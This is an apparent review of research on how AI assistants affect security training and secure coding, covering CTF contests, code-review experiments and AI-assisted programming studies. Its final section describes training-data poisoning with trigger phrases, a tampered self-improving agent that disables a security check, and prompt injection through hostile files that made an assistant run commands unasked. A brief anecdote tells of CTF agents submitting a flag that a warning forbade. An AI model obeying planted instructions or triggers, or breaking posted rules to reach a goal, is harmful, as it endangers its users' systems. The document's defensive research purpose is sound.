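CTF has become a poorer measure of what students can do, because AI agents can solve many of the puzzles. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, who lead a student competition programme at the University of Warwick, give an example in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026). Before one university contest for beginners, they asked the organisers about the rules on AI. The organisers replied that LLMs were not much help and that the contest needed no policy. Macaulay and colleagues later built an experimental agent that downloaded every puzzle and started a separate solver on each.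 It solved twenty of them in under ten minutes.

AI has also done well in harder contests. At Insomni'hack, the top team used it to solve 27 of 30 puzzles. Of the other three, one involved about eight gigabytes of data, which the organisers had to hand out physically because AI tools couldn't take it in. Another was a video game on a physical console, and the third required players to persuade the organisers to give something away. At the 2026 qualifying round of DiceCTF, LLMs solved nearly all the puzzles on attacking compiled programs, a category that experienced players had thought was safe from AI.

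Cryptography was the first category that AI models could solve, because its puzzles usually consist of readable code and text that a player can paste into a chat. Compiled programs took longer, because they aren't readable as text and attacking one means running it in a debugger, looking at the result and trying again. Agents removed that obstacle, since they can operate the debugger themselves and recover from a wrong first guess. Early models could also take in only roughly 8,000 to 16,000 tokens (fragments of words) at once, often too few for a whole puzzle, while by early 2026 some could take in close to a million.

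The puzzles that agents now reliably solve include classic SQL injection and basic mistakes with AES encryption, both standard beginner material. A student can therefore use an agent to collect the flags for the flaws that matter most in an audit without reading the vulnerable code.

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) reported much weaker results. The study gave ten models ten puzzles of low to moderate difficulty, each requiring an agent to break into a complete simulated computer in several stages. The best model completed only 35% of the intermediate steps on average. The two results are compatible, because this study excluded models above a price limit, ran all ten in the same simple agent program, and used long break-ins, while contests consist largely of short puzzles. Macaulay and colleagues found that the program around a model affects its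 CTF results more than the step from one generation of models to the next. The 35% therefore describes cheaper models in a basic set-up, and a student with a stronger assistant could expect better results.

The effect of this on learning is much less certain. Macaulay and colleagues interviewed three volunteers, all experienced players or organisers, one of whom had seen an outline of the study's argument beforehand. They present the interviews as illustrations. One player had intended to learn cryptography but saw no need after finding that a model could do it all. Another had helped to run an event for younger entrants that gave them a model that could explain concepts but not find flaws or solve puzzles. Many teams tried to get answers from it, failed, and then lost interest instead of working on the puzzle. The third, who designs puzzles, compared banning AI to banning calculators, but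 also worried that juniors were skipping the hours of practice that build understanding.

Macaulay and colleagues also give examples of AI helping newcomers learn. When one player was stuck on a puzzle that accepted only printable characters as input, an assistant told the player what kind of restriction this was and which technique to read about, without solving the puzzle, and the player kept going. In another puzzle, players had to work out a ship's route from tracking records. The assistant gave a confident but wrong answer, and the player discovered the error only by going back to the records and repeating the distance calculations by hand. The player found this checking more instructive than anything else in the puzzle.

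That episode is more like an audit than capturing a flag is, because the player had to decide whether to believe an assistant's plausible work. But it is one anecdote, and the player could check the work against raw data. A student who gets a working function from an assistant has no such record of the right answer.

Xi and colleagues have more systematic evidence on whether contestants check AI output, from the contest that required teams to submit their chat logs. In the main track of the 2025 edition, 22 teams submitted valid solutions to a set of 16 puzzles. The 17 teams that worked through a chat with a model solved 2.7 puzzles on average, the two that left the solving to an agent averaged 5.5, and the three that combined the methods averaged 7.7. Xi and colleagues caution that the teams with agents probably already had more experience, and five teams are too few to separate the effect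 of the method from that of the people.

They then had an LLM classify 48 of the chat logs. In 29 of them (60%), the model led the work, and the contestants mainly asked it for the next step or the whole solution. These conversations averaged fewer than two exchanges. Contestants shared the reasoning with the model or led it themselves in only eight logs. They tried to validate the model's answers in 19 of the 48 logs. In 26, they made repeated attempts without working out why the last one failed, which Xi and colleagues call blind iteration. Two human reviewers checked 15 of the classifications and agreed with 12, so the exact counts are uncertain.

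Some teams did better. One used a standard prompt to have the model read a puzzle's code, list the likely vulnerabilities and explain how to exploit each one, then tested the most promising suggestion. A student could audit code in much the same way, checking the assistant's suggestions before accepting them. But an auditor has no flag to confirm a suggestion, and nobody points out the flaws the assistant missed.

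Xi and colleagues recorded how contestants behaved and which puzzles they solved, but didn't measure learning. They plan to add tests before and after future contests. Reliance on the model was common in the logs, but until someone runs such tests, it is unknown whether contestants who relied on it learned less than those who questioned it.

### How organisers have responded

Some organisers have tried to keep AI out of their contests. National teams in Europe, including the UK's, have held supervised finals under exam conditions. The UK organisers gave players locked-down laptops that blocked copying and pasting. One competitor still reached an AI feature through a search page, which the organisers noticed in the network traffic. LakeCTF, an in-person contest, also banned search engines and code autocompletion. None of these measures work for online qualifying rounds, where players are at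 home and just as tempted to use AI.

Other contests allow AI but ask players to declare it. KalmarCTF kept a separate scoreboard for people who competed without AI, but offered no prizes on it. One interviewee said a similar division at another event attracted little interest because there was no reward for entering it. The 2026 qualifying round of the DEF CON contest allowed AI as long as it didn't solve a puzzle outright, and let players classify themselves as using no AI, using a little, or leading the work themselves.

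A few organisers design puzzles that AI handles badly. Silly CTF included a flag in text that warned readers they would be banned for submitting it. People obeyed the warning, but agents instructed to collect flags submitted the flag. Such tricks stop working once players know about them, and new kinds of hard puzzle tend to stay hard for AI only until someone publishes a solution that later models can learn from.

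Enforcement was most thorough at RitzSec, an online contest that allowed limited help from AI but did not allow teams to solve puzzles entirely with it. The organisers banned about a hundred teams after the event. They required written explanations from teams in line for prizes, interviewed the top teams about the hardest puzzles, and looked for invented flags, which a model may produce but a person almost never does. They treated suspiciously fast solutions only as a reason to investigate.

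Macaulay and colleagues recommend that organisers first decide what a contest is for. An event meant for learning could allow AI openly and use it as a tutor, while one that ranks players would need restrictions and checks. They have not yet tried this framework in a live contest, and they based it on the three interviews and their own observations of contests.

RitzSec's requirement for explanations is probably the most useful of these measures for a teacher. In 2020, Vykopal and colleagues, concerned about students copying from one another, similarly advised instructors to have some students demonstrate in person how they solved a puzzle. Explaining why a piece of code is vulnerable and how to repair it is also closer to what an auditor has to produce than submitting a flag is.

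## Experiments on finding flaws in code written by people

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's change before it is added to the project, much as a student might read an AI assistant's suggestion before accepting it. Experiments on code review therefore give a baseline for auditing AI-written code, and some also measure how much better reviewers do once someone mentions security.

### Code review with and without a security cue

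In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people, most of them working software engineers, review 160 lines of Java that registered new users of a website. The researchers had planted two flaws: the program hashed passwords with MD5, and whenever a database query failed, it copied the query into a log file along with the user's email address and unencrypted password. Reviewers were to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests, so they could find the flaws only by reading.

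The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups. The first got no security instruction. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The third got the same instruction plus a checklist of 22 security questions, condensed from OWASP's list of 78, with one question for each planted flaw. The fourth got that instruction plus a checklist of seven questions, all relevant to this code.

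| Group | Reviewers | Found the MD5 flaw | Found the password in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 7 (21%) | 1 (3%) |
| Instruction | 41 | 25 (61%) | 19 (46%) |
| Instruction and checklist | 35 | 20 (57%) | 16 (46%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 28 (68%) | 19 (46%) |

Of the 117 reviewers given an instruction, 84 (72%) found at least one flaw, compared with 8 of the 33 given no instruction (24%). Braz and colleagues describe the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but this is a ratio of odds, meaning the number who succeeded divided by the number who failed (84 to 33 with an instruction and 8 to 25 without). The instructed reviewers' success rate was three times as high, which is still a large effect for a sentence or two of text.

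The checklists added no measurable benefit to the instruction. The group with the tailored checklist found the MD5 flaw slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some reviewers ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review. Groups of about 40 are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but 22 of 41 reviewers missed the password in the log even with a list that pointed to the right places.

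The scores count only the planted flaws, and no reviewer saw a version of the code without them. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from reading the code better and how much from reporting problems more readily.

The same group ran an earlier experiment, reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021). They had 146 people review a change to a program for managing employees' holidays, again without mentioning security. For 80 of them, the change contained a more famous flaw, an SQL injection much like the one in `find_user`. The other 66 reviewed a version that failed to reject negative numbers, which users could exploit.

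On first reading, 52 of the 80 reviewers found the SQL injection, but only 14 of the 66 found the unchecked number. The researchers then told those who had missed the vulnerability that the code contained one, without saying what kind, and invited them to look again. This time 13 of the remaining 28 found the SQL injection, and 7 of the remaining 52 found the unchecked number. Fifteen reviewers never found the SQL injection, one of the best-known flaws in computing. All 13 who found it on the second look said one reason they had missed it was that they needed a reminder to focus on security.

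This experiment had no group that reread the code without a warning, so the second reading alone might have helped. But the code also contained an ordinary bug, and nobody who had missed it the first time reported it on the second reading, which suggests the warning mattered more than the extra time. The 2022 experiment is stronger evidence for this because it assigned participants to groups at random.

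The two experiments show that how often people find a flaw unprompted depends heavily on the flaw, with 65% finding the SQL injection and 3% finding the password in the log. Most reviewers who spotted the SQL injection at once explained that it was common and easy to notice. AI models now avoid SQL injection in most of Veracode's tasks, so 65% is probably too high a baseline for finding the flaws that remain in their code.

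Reviewers may not realize how seldom they think about security. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked 182 developers an open question about what they focus on in reviews, and nine mentioned security. Once the survey mentioned vulnerabilities, 111 said they always considered them. In separate interviews, seven of ten developers assumed that another team or another part of the system took care of security. Students could easily assume that an AI tool has taken care of it if the tool seems to know more than they do.

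### Writing password storage with and without a security cue

The same pattern appears when people write code themselves. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues gave 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn up to a working day to program user registration for a social network. Ten were told to store the passwords securely. The other ten believed the study was about how easy Java frameworks are to use.

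None of the students without the instruction stored passwords securely. Of the ten with it, seven hashed the passwords, and four of them met the researchers' standard of at least 6 out of 7 points for features such as a slow hash function and a random salt.

In interviews afterwards, nine of the ten students without the instruction showed at least a basic understanding of hashing, and six could explain it in some depth. In a pilot round, several students who had finished the task opened a questionnaire that mentioned secure password storage, then went back and added it to their code without any teaching in between.

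*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extended the study to 40 students. Fourteen of the 20 with the instruction attempted secure storage, compared with two of the 20 without it.

Many students who had failed to store passwords securely said they would have stored them securely for a real employer. To test that, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelance programmers to finish the registration page of a photo-sharing site. They excluded one freelancer who suspected a study. Of the 21 whose job description asked for secure storage, 13 hashed the passwords in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 whose description didn't. The odds ratio was 6.55, although with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.4 to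 37.

Whenever a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers asked for secure storage. Eighteen freelancers received this request, and 12 of them then hashed the passwords. One switched from plain text to bcrypt, a sound choice, in four minutes, so that freelancer either already knew the right method or knew where to find it.

Other groups of programmers behaved similarly. In *Replication*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew they were taking part in research. Fifteen of the 22 given the instruction wrote secure code, compared with 5 of the 21 without it. Company developers did better overall than students or freelancers, but they too behaved differently without the instruction (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022, *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*).

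In one study in the series, *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers* (2021), Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues asked 44 freelancers to review code for storing passwords instead of writing it. The code worked but was insecure, and almost half of the freelancers wanted to release it. Prompting half of the 44 to consider security significantly raised that group's awareness of it. The freelancers said they felt responsible for security, but their reviews mostly did not focus on it.

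### Why a cue is not enough for everyone

All these experiments suggest that many people know about a flaw but don't use that knowledge until something reminds them to. The lack of a reminder doesn't explain every missed flaw, though. Even with a cue, 33 of the 117 instructed reviewers (28%) in the 2022 experiment found neither flaw, and only 43 found both.

This table compares how often reviewers missed each flaw with and without a cue. The last column shows how much the cue reduced misses.

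| Flaw | Missed without a cue | Missed with a cue | Reduction in misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 for passwords (2022) | 26 of 33 (79%) | 44 of 117 (38%) | 52% |
| Password in the log (2022) | 32 of 33 (97%) | 63 of 117 (54%) | 44% |
| SQL injection (2021) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 15 of 80 (19%) | 46% |
| Unchecked number (2021) | 52 of 66 (79%) | 45 of 66 (68%) | 13% |

The cue removed roughly half the misses for three of the flaws and far fewer for the unchecked number. (The 2021 rows follow the same people before and after the warning, while the 2022 rows compare different people.) Braz and colleagues explain the smaller effect on the unchecked number by how familiar the attack is. Textbooks and even popular comics show what SQL injection looks like, but reviewers have to work out for themselves how an attacker could use a negative number. Reviewers who are told to check for security flaws still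 need some idea of what to look for.

Reviewers' own explanations support this. In the group given only the instruction, most of those who missed the MD5 flaw lacked the knowledge to spot it, while most of those who missed the password in the log had overlooked it. One reviewer with a checklist considered MD5 and decided that it was a good choice. The checklist led that reviewer to the right line, but the reviewer didn't know that MD5 is unsafe for passwords.

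The freelancers' code also shows a lack of knowledge. Of the 13 who had the instruction and hashed the passwords at the first attempt, five used plain MD5 and only five met the researchers' standard. Eight of the 43 freelancers ended up storing passwords in Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and one of them insisted that the result was "very tough to decrypt". Four of those eight had the instruction from the start.

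People writing code, though, can sometimes make up for missing knowledge. One Bonn student couldn't explain hashing correctly but stored passwords securely by using a ready-made function from the Spring framework. An author who knows that passwords need protection can search for a method, whereas an auditor who doesn't suspect MD5 has no reason to look it up. The cue may therefore be less useful to an auditor than to an author with the same knowledge.

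Telling developers to plan before they code seems to help much less than mentioning security. Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021), in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, asked 138 developers to write code that stored a password, and told some of them to write a specification (a description of what the code should do) first. On the Bonn researchers' seven-point scale, those told to plan averaged 1.03 and the rest 0.47, a significant but small difference. Only 53 of the 138 scored any points. Many thought they were following good practice, so those who planned may have planned the wrong thing.

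These results leave a clear role for teaching, since courses can supply knowledge that a cue cannot, but there is little direct evidence that they do. In the 2021 review experiment, people who had attended security courses or training found the SQL injection more often, but the link was no longer significant after adjustment for other differences between reviewers. People who reported actively considering vulnerabilities when they wrote code did better even after that adjustment. In the 2022 experiment, the same habit predicted finding the password in the log but not the MD5 flaw. However, those reviewers described their habits only after learning what the flaws were, so their success or failure may have influenced their answers.

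### What these results mean for AI-written code

The experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and used only code written by people. They are still relevant because reviewing code is much the same task whoever wrote it, and AI assistants make many of the same mistakes as people.

The results without a cue may overstate how well students would do. Every reviewer in the Braz experiments knew that the job was to read the code and comment on it, whereas a student using an assistant may read hardly any of the code. Most of the reviewers also had several years of professional experience. On the other hand, they had no stake in the program, and people may read more carefully when a mistake would harm their own users.

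The effect of knowing that a machine wrote the code is harder to predict. Students might trust an assistant more than a colleague because it writes fluently and explains its choices, or less because they have heard that it makes mistakes. They also see far more code in a day than the one short change these reviewers had to judge, so a cue given minutes before a single review may have less effect by the hundredth suggestion. Hallett and colleagues warn that constant prompting risks security fatigue, in which people stop responding to security advice. Experiments have since begun to test cues for people working with AI assistants.

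Nobody in these studies tried to hide a flaw from the reviewers. The researchers chose flaws that a reader could find in the code on the screen, and checked that they were neither too easy nor too hard to find. An attacker who controls an assistant would have good reason to prefer flaws like the unchecked number, which two-thirds of reviewers missed even after learning that the code contained a vulnerability.

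## Experiments and observation with ordinary AI assistants

Since 2022, researchers have given programmers ordinary AI assistants, which nobody had tampered with, and looked for flaws in the resulting programs. The participants were writing programs, not auditing them, so the results measure auditing only indirectly. If an assistant introduced a flaw that remained in the final program, its user failed to catch it. But a program may have no flaws simply because the assistant wrote good code.

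### Two early experiments

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly undergraduates, two hours to solve short programming problems. They randomly chose 33 to work with an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. The other 14 worked without an assistant, and everyone could search the web. The instructions for both groups described the problems as security-related.

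| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message cryptographically (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The assistant's users did worse on every task except the one in C. In the folder task, the assistant's code often checked only that a file's path began with the folder's name, `/safedir`. A path such as `/safedir/../secrets` passes that check, although `..` leads back out of the folder. In the database task, 36% of the assistant's users submitted code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others. One participant received a signing function that wouldn't run, added the missing import, and submitted the code after it passed the participant's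 own tests, although it was insecure.

The size of the harm is uncertain because only 14 people worked without an assistant, so each one accounts for about seven percentage points in that group's results. When Perry and colleagues combined the five tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the gap between the groups narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

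On every task, the assistant's users also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other group did. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, those with the assistant rated their code's security at 3.5 on average, and those without it at 2.0. In the folder task, users with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0, compared with 1.5 for users with secure answers. Distrust may have made people check more carefully, or people who already knew about the flaw may have noticed the assistant's mistake and trusted it less.

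Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring result in *Lost at C*. They had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C over two weeks. Half of the students received suggestions from a different Codex model, which appeared in grey as they typed and could be accepted with a key press. Three researchers then read all the programs together, without knowing which group each came from. This took them 22 hours, or about one hour of expert time per program of roughly 250 to 280 lines. They read the code by hand because the static analysis tools they considered raised too many false alarms and missed too many flaws.

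The students with the assistant produced severe security bugs at a rate no more than 10% above that of the other students. Sandoval and colleagues chose this 10% limit in advance, following a method from medical trials for testing whether a treatment's side effects are tolerable. If students without the assistant made 100 bugs in a given amount of code, the test was whether students with it would make fewer than 110. The assistant passed, so the true difference could be smaller than 10% or even in its favour. Others have since misreported the limit as the measured difference. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), for example, describes the assistant as causing "only 10% more security bugs".

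In the assisted group, 63% of the bugs began in code that students wrote themselves and 36% in suggestions they accepted. The split also depends on how much of the code came from each source, so it doesn't show that the suggestions were safer. One student submitted, unchanged, a suggested function for turning a list item into text. The function passed the basic tests, but it copied an item name of any length into a fixed-size buffer. That mistake, called an out-of-bounds write, was first on MITRE's Top 25 that year.

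### Why the two results differ

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. In Perry's Python and JavaScript tasks, security often depended on a single choice, such as which library to use or whether to put a placeholder in a query. If the assistant suggested the insecure option, everyone who accepted its answer got the same flaw. In C, programmers manage memory by hand and make many mistakes even without an assistant, so an assistant has less room to make things worse.

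The only C task in Perry's study fits this explanation, since participants with the assistant did no worse on it than those without. But it is a weak test, because the assistant often answered in JavaScript or Go, and nobody copied its output directly into their C solution.

The assistants also worked differently. Perry's participants could ask for a whole solution and paste it in, while Sandoval's students got short suggestions inside a file they were already writing. Perry's participants had the more powerful model, so Sandoval's students can't have done better because of a better assistant. Sandoval's students also had two weeks instead of two hours, which left more time to read the suggestions they had accepted.

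### Developers told to mind security

Later experiments have found less harm, and sometimes a benefit. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an experiment by Asare and colleagues, 25 students and professionals wrote two C programs, and those with GitHub Copilot produced more secure solutions to the harder problem.

Jost and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with 159 developers from the freelancing site Upwork. They assigned 53 to work without AI, 53 to use the free version of Google's Gemini and 53 to use the paid version. Each developer wrote four parts of a Python web application that stores a user's list of websites: registration, login, adding a website and deleting one. In the instructions, the researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security and mentioned that users would later be able to share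 their lists publicly.

Two researchers checked each program for five flaws and gave one point for each flaw avoided. Among the 138 programs that worked, the average score was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but these differences were not statistically significant. On average, developers left about three of the five flaws in their programs, despite the instruction.

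| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Developers who used Gemini stored passwords insecurely about half as often as those without AI and left fewer SQL injection flaws. Gemini made almost no difference to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended. Only four of the 159 developers said they had taken measures against it. As with the unchecked number in the code reviews, a general instruction to be careful seems to help little with a flaw people don't think of.

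Developers with more programming experience tended to do better on security. An additional standard deviation of experience, about five years, was associated with 43% higher odds of avoiding a flaw according to the paper's text, but 23% according to its results table. The correlation between experience and score was only 0.2, so experience explains little of the difference between developers.

Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini can't fully replace experience, but their figures support this less firmly than their wording suggests. Paid Gemini raised the odds of avoiding a flaw by 54% compared with no AI, a larger increase than five years of experience gave. This result was significant before the correction for comparing three groups, but not after it (p = 0.065). The researchers had planned for 159 programs but could score only 138, which made a modest benefit harder to detect. They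 also excluded 30 people who hadn't kept to their assigned tools, which may have made the groups less comparable.

The experiment gives little sign that AI made developers overconfident. They rated the security of their own programs at 5.2 out of 7 without AI, 5.4 with free Gemini and 5.5 with paid Gemini. All three groups were too optimistic about their programs' security, given how many flaws they left in them.

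### Instructions to store passwords securely

Everyone in that experiment had a security cue. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) also tested people without such a cue when they repeated the password-storage experiments from Bonn in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*. They told some programmers to use an AI tool of their choice, some to store passwords securely and some to do both, and gave the rest neither instruction. Programmers without the AI instruction could still use an assistant.

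They first ran the experiment in 2023, in a laboratory with 21 computer science students. Only eight got the registration page to work, mostly because of trouble with the database set-up. The scores are therefore of little use, but the screen recordings are more informative. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt and several other changes to one student, who had the AI instruction but not the security one. The student made every change except adding bcrypt. Two students who did have the security instruction gave up on bcrypt because they couldn't install the library. They asked ChatGPT for a way to hash passwords without it and got code that used SHA-256, a fast hash like MD5. One of the two versions also left out the salt.

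Fourteen of the 21 students said they didn't trust an assistant's security advice, and eleven stressed the importance of checking its answers. In the recordings, only two checked each piece of code before using it.

In 2024, Yardim and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 80 freelancers, assigning 20 to each set of instructions. As in the Bonn experiments, they scored programs out of seven and asked for a secure version if the first submission stored passwords in readable form.

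| Instruction | Average first score (out of 7) | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The security instruction raised scores on first submissions significantly, whether or not it came with the instruction to use AI. Of the 40 freelancers without it, 32 stored passwords in readable form in their first submission, compared with 9 of the 40 who had it. Using an assistant did little to close this gap. Of the 22 freelancers who used one without the security instruction, 17 stored readable passwords at first, two submitted programs that didn't work, and only three hashed the passwords.

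The later request for secure storage also worked. Of the 41 freelancers who received it, 35 submitted a new version. The other six refused to change anything, and three of them were confident that their passwords were "encrypted" when they had only encoded them in Base64. The group that had started with no instruction ended with the highest average score. This suggests that prompting students to reconsider security after the program works can be as useful as prompting them at the start.

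The evidence that AI itself improved security is weaker. Among freelancers who had both the AI and security instructions, those who used an assistant scored significantly higher than those who didn't. But six of the seven who ignored the instruction to use AI also ignored the security instruction at first, so they may have paid less attention to the task. The comparison is fairer among freelancers who had only the security instruction, because those who didn't use an assistant weren't ignoring an instruction. The eleven who used one averaged 4.2 on their first submission and the nine who didn't averaged 3.7, a small gap for groups of that size.

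Yardim and colleagues also compared their freelancers with those the fake start-up hired in 2019. Average first scores rose from 0.4 to 1.3 without the security instruction and from 1.8 to 4.0 with it. They credit AI assistance for the improvement, but the two groups came from different freelancing sites five years apart, and developers may have learned more about password storage in the meantime.

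The assistants in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones, which pass most of Veracode's cryptography tasks, may hash passwords without being asked. That would make a reminder about passwords unnecessary, but assistants still tend to introduce other flaws.

### From writing securely to reviewing for security

A programmer who writes `find_user` by hand has to decide how to put the user's name into the query, and one who knows about SQL injection can prevent the flaw at that point. When an assistant writes the function, the programmer doesn't make that decision, and their next chance to apply that knowledge is when they read the code.

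Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, argue that AI assistants are shifting security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. They consider this a problem because review comes late, competes with deadlines and varies in thoroughness. Several professionals they interviewed said they reviewed code for real products more strictly than code for internal use or experiments.

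Their evidence comes from 15 professional software engineers with one to five years of experience. The researchers first interviewed each engineer about security and AI. Fourteen then did a programming task with Gemini CLI, an agent that can edit files and run commands, while the researchers watched. Participants could choose to add a feature that updates user profiles, start a new project, or fix a bug that mixed up files when several people uploaded them at once. The task descriptions did not mention security.

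None of the 14 engineers mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had just been discussing it and some had described the relevant risks in detail. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the number as 12 of 14.) Bappy and colleagues call this the prompting gap. They blame the design of the tools more than the engineers, because people use an assistant by describing what the program should do, which makes it easy to leave out security.

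Only two engineers found a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. One noticed missing authorization in the new profile feature, which took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The other fixed the original bug and then asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained. Gemini's answer included the risk that someone could overload the service, which the engineer hadn't considered. Teachers could easily teach students to ask this question, but its usefulness depends on the assistant giving an honest and competent answer.

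The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. One of them said the same result wouldn't have been good enough in a real job, so the low stakes may have made engineers less careful. The interview beforehand may also have affected the results, by making them more careful.

A sample of 15 working engineers can show that a behaviour exists and suggest reasons for it, but not how common it is. The researchers also recruited through professional contacts, so the sample wasn't random. Even in a random sample, a result of none in 14 would be compatible with nearly a fifth of engineers mentioning security in their first prompt, and a result of two in 14 would be compatible with anywhere from about 2% to 43% of engineers catching an unstated flaw.

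The finding that experience made no difference has the same limit. Bappy and colleagues grouped the engineers by whether they had started work before, during or after the spread of AI tools, and the two who caught flaws came from different groups. Two successes are far too few to show that experience doesn't matter. Jost's experiment, with 138 scored programs, was large enough to detect a modest effect of experience.

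The evidence that security thinking has moved also comes mainly from the engineers' own accounts, because the researchers didn't watch the same engineers work without AI. In the Bonn experiments, most people who wrote code by hand also ignored password security until someone mentioned it. AI may therefore have moved security thinking for programmers who used to do it while writing code, and changed little for the many who never did.

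If the claim is right, a student who uses an assistant will rely more on skill at finding flaws in existing code than on skill at writing safe code. An assistant may not make flaws easier to fix. Yardim and colleagues cite a study by Tony and colleagues in which people fixed vulnerabilities more effectively without an assistant than with one.

### Whether a background in security helped

Gəruslu and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of AI-generated code and list the developer's expertise, the prompt's design and the task description among the main influences on the code's quality. They describe the evidence as fragmented. The studies' findings on security expertise in particular conflict.

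In Perry's experiment, people who had taken a security class gave more secure answers across the five tasks (p = 0.049). Working without the assistant was about as strongly linked to secure answers. People with security experience also copied less of the assistant's output in two tasks. They copied 9% of its answers on encryption, compared with 22% for people without such experience, and 7% on the database task, compared with 25%. The two groups copied about equally often on the signing and folder tasks. This difference between tasks may be because security courses usually cover SQL injection and weak encryption, so people who had taken one could recognise bad answers to the database and encryption tasks.

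Jost's larger experiment found no such benefit. Developers with some background in security averaged 1.95 out of 5, and those without any averaged 2.20, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among users of paid Gemini, the averages were 2.00 and 2.68. Jost and colleagues suggest that people who feel sure of their security skills may check less carefully. Their category may also have been too broad, since it included anyone who had taken a short course, held a security degree or worked on security as a hobby. Neither experiment assigned people to training at random, so people who had chosen to study security may have differed in other ways.

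One engineer in Bappy's study said that capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises and security blogs had taught them to recognise broken access control and SQL injection in an assistant's code. That engineer was not one of the two who caught an unstated flaw. This single session can't show whether CTF practice helps, because the engineer had chosen the debugging task, where neither broken access control nor SQL injection was the main risk.

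## Incidents and demonstrations: what fails when the assistant is compromised

The flaws that assistants introduced in those experiments were accidental. An attacker can influence an assistant by planting material in its training data, hiding instructions in text it reads, or altering the software that connects the model to the programmer's computer. So far, tampering with training data has mostly been limited to laboratory demonstrations, but attackers have used hostile instructions and altered software against real users.

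### Tampered training data

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker who plants text there usually wants the model to misbehave only when a request contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger, because users would soon notice a model that misbehaved all the time.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much planted text it takes to poison a language model. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger with gibberish. A hundred documents had no clear effect, but 250 were enough to make models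 of every size produce gibberish after the trigger. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would have made large models almost impossible to poison.

Gibberish is harmless and easy to notice. In further experiments, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, or answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a trigger could make a model write insecure code, and their models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

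Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, did test for insecure code. They studied three experimental agents that score themselves on practice tasks and then rewrite their own instructions and tools. They tampered with the practice tasks but not the underlying models. One agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, then frequently turned off a security check in its code when asked for ordinary code to fetch a web page. The check confirms that a program is connected to the real website, and without it an attacker on the network can read or change the traffic. The code still fetches the page, so it passes a functional test, as `find_user` does.

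The attack often failed. Some flaws never carried over from the practice tasks, and the attack worked on another agent only after Roesner and Kohno changed one of the agent's internal prompts, which a real attacker could not have done. When the attack did work, the agent often kept writing the flaw even after more rounds of practice on clean tasks.

### Hostile instructions in text the assistant reads

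An assistant reads project files, documentation and error messages as well as the user's request, and all of these reach the model as text. The model can therefore mistake a sentence in a file for an instruction from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

*Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), from Amazon's cloud-computing company AWS, describes such weaknesses in AWS's own programming tools. A hostile file could lead the Q assistant to run certain commands on the user's computer without asking. The user only had to have a chat open and let the assistant look at the file. In some cases, invisible characters could disguise the commands, so a person reading the file first might have noticed nothing odd. AWS changed the tools to ask a person before running those commands.

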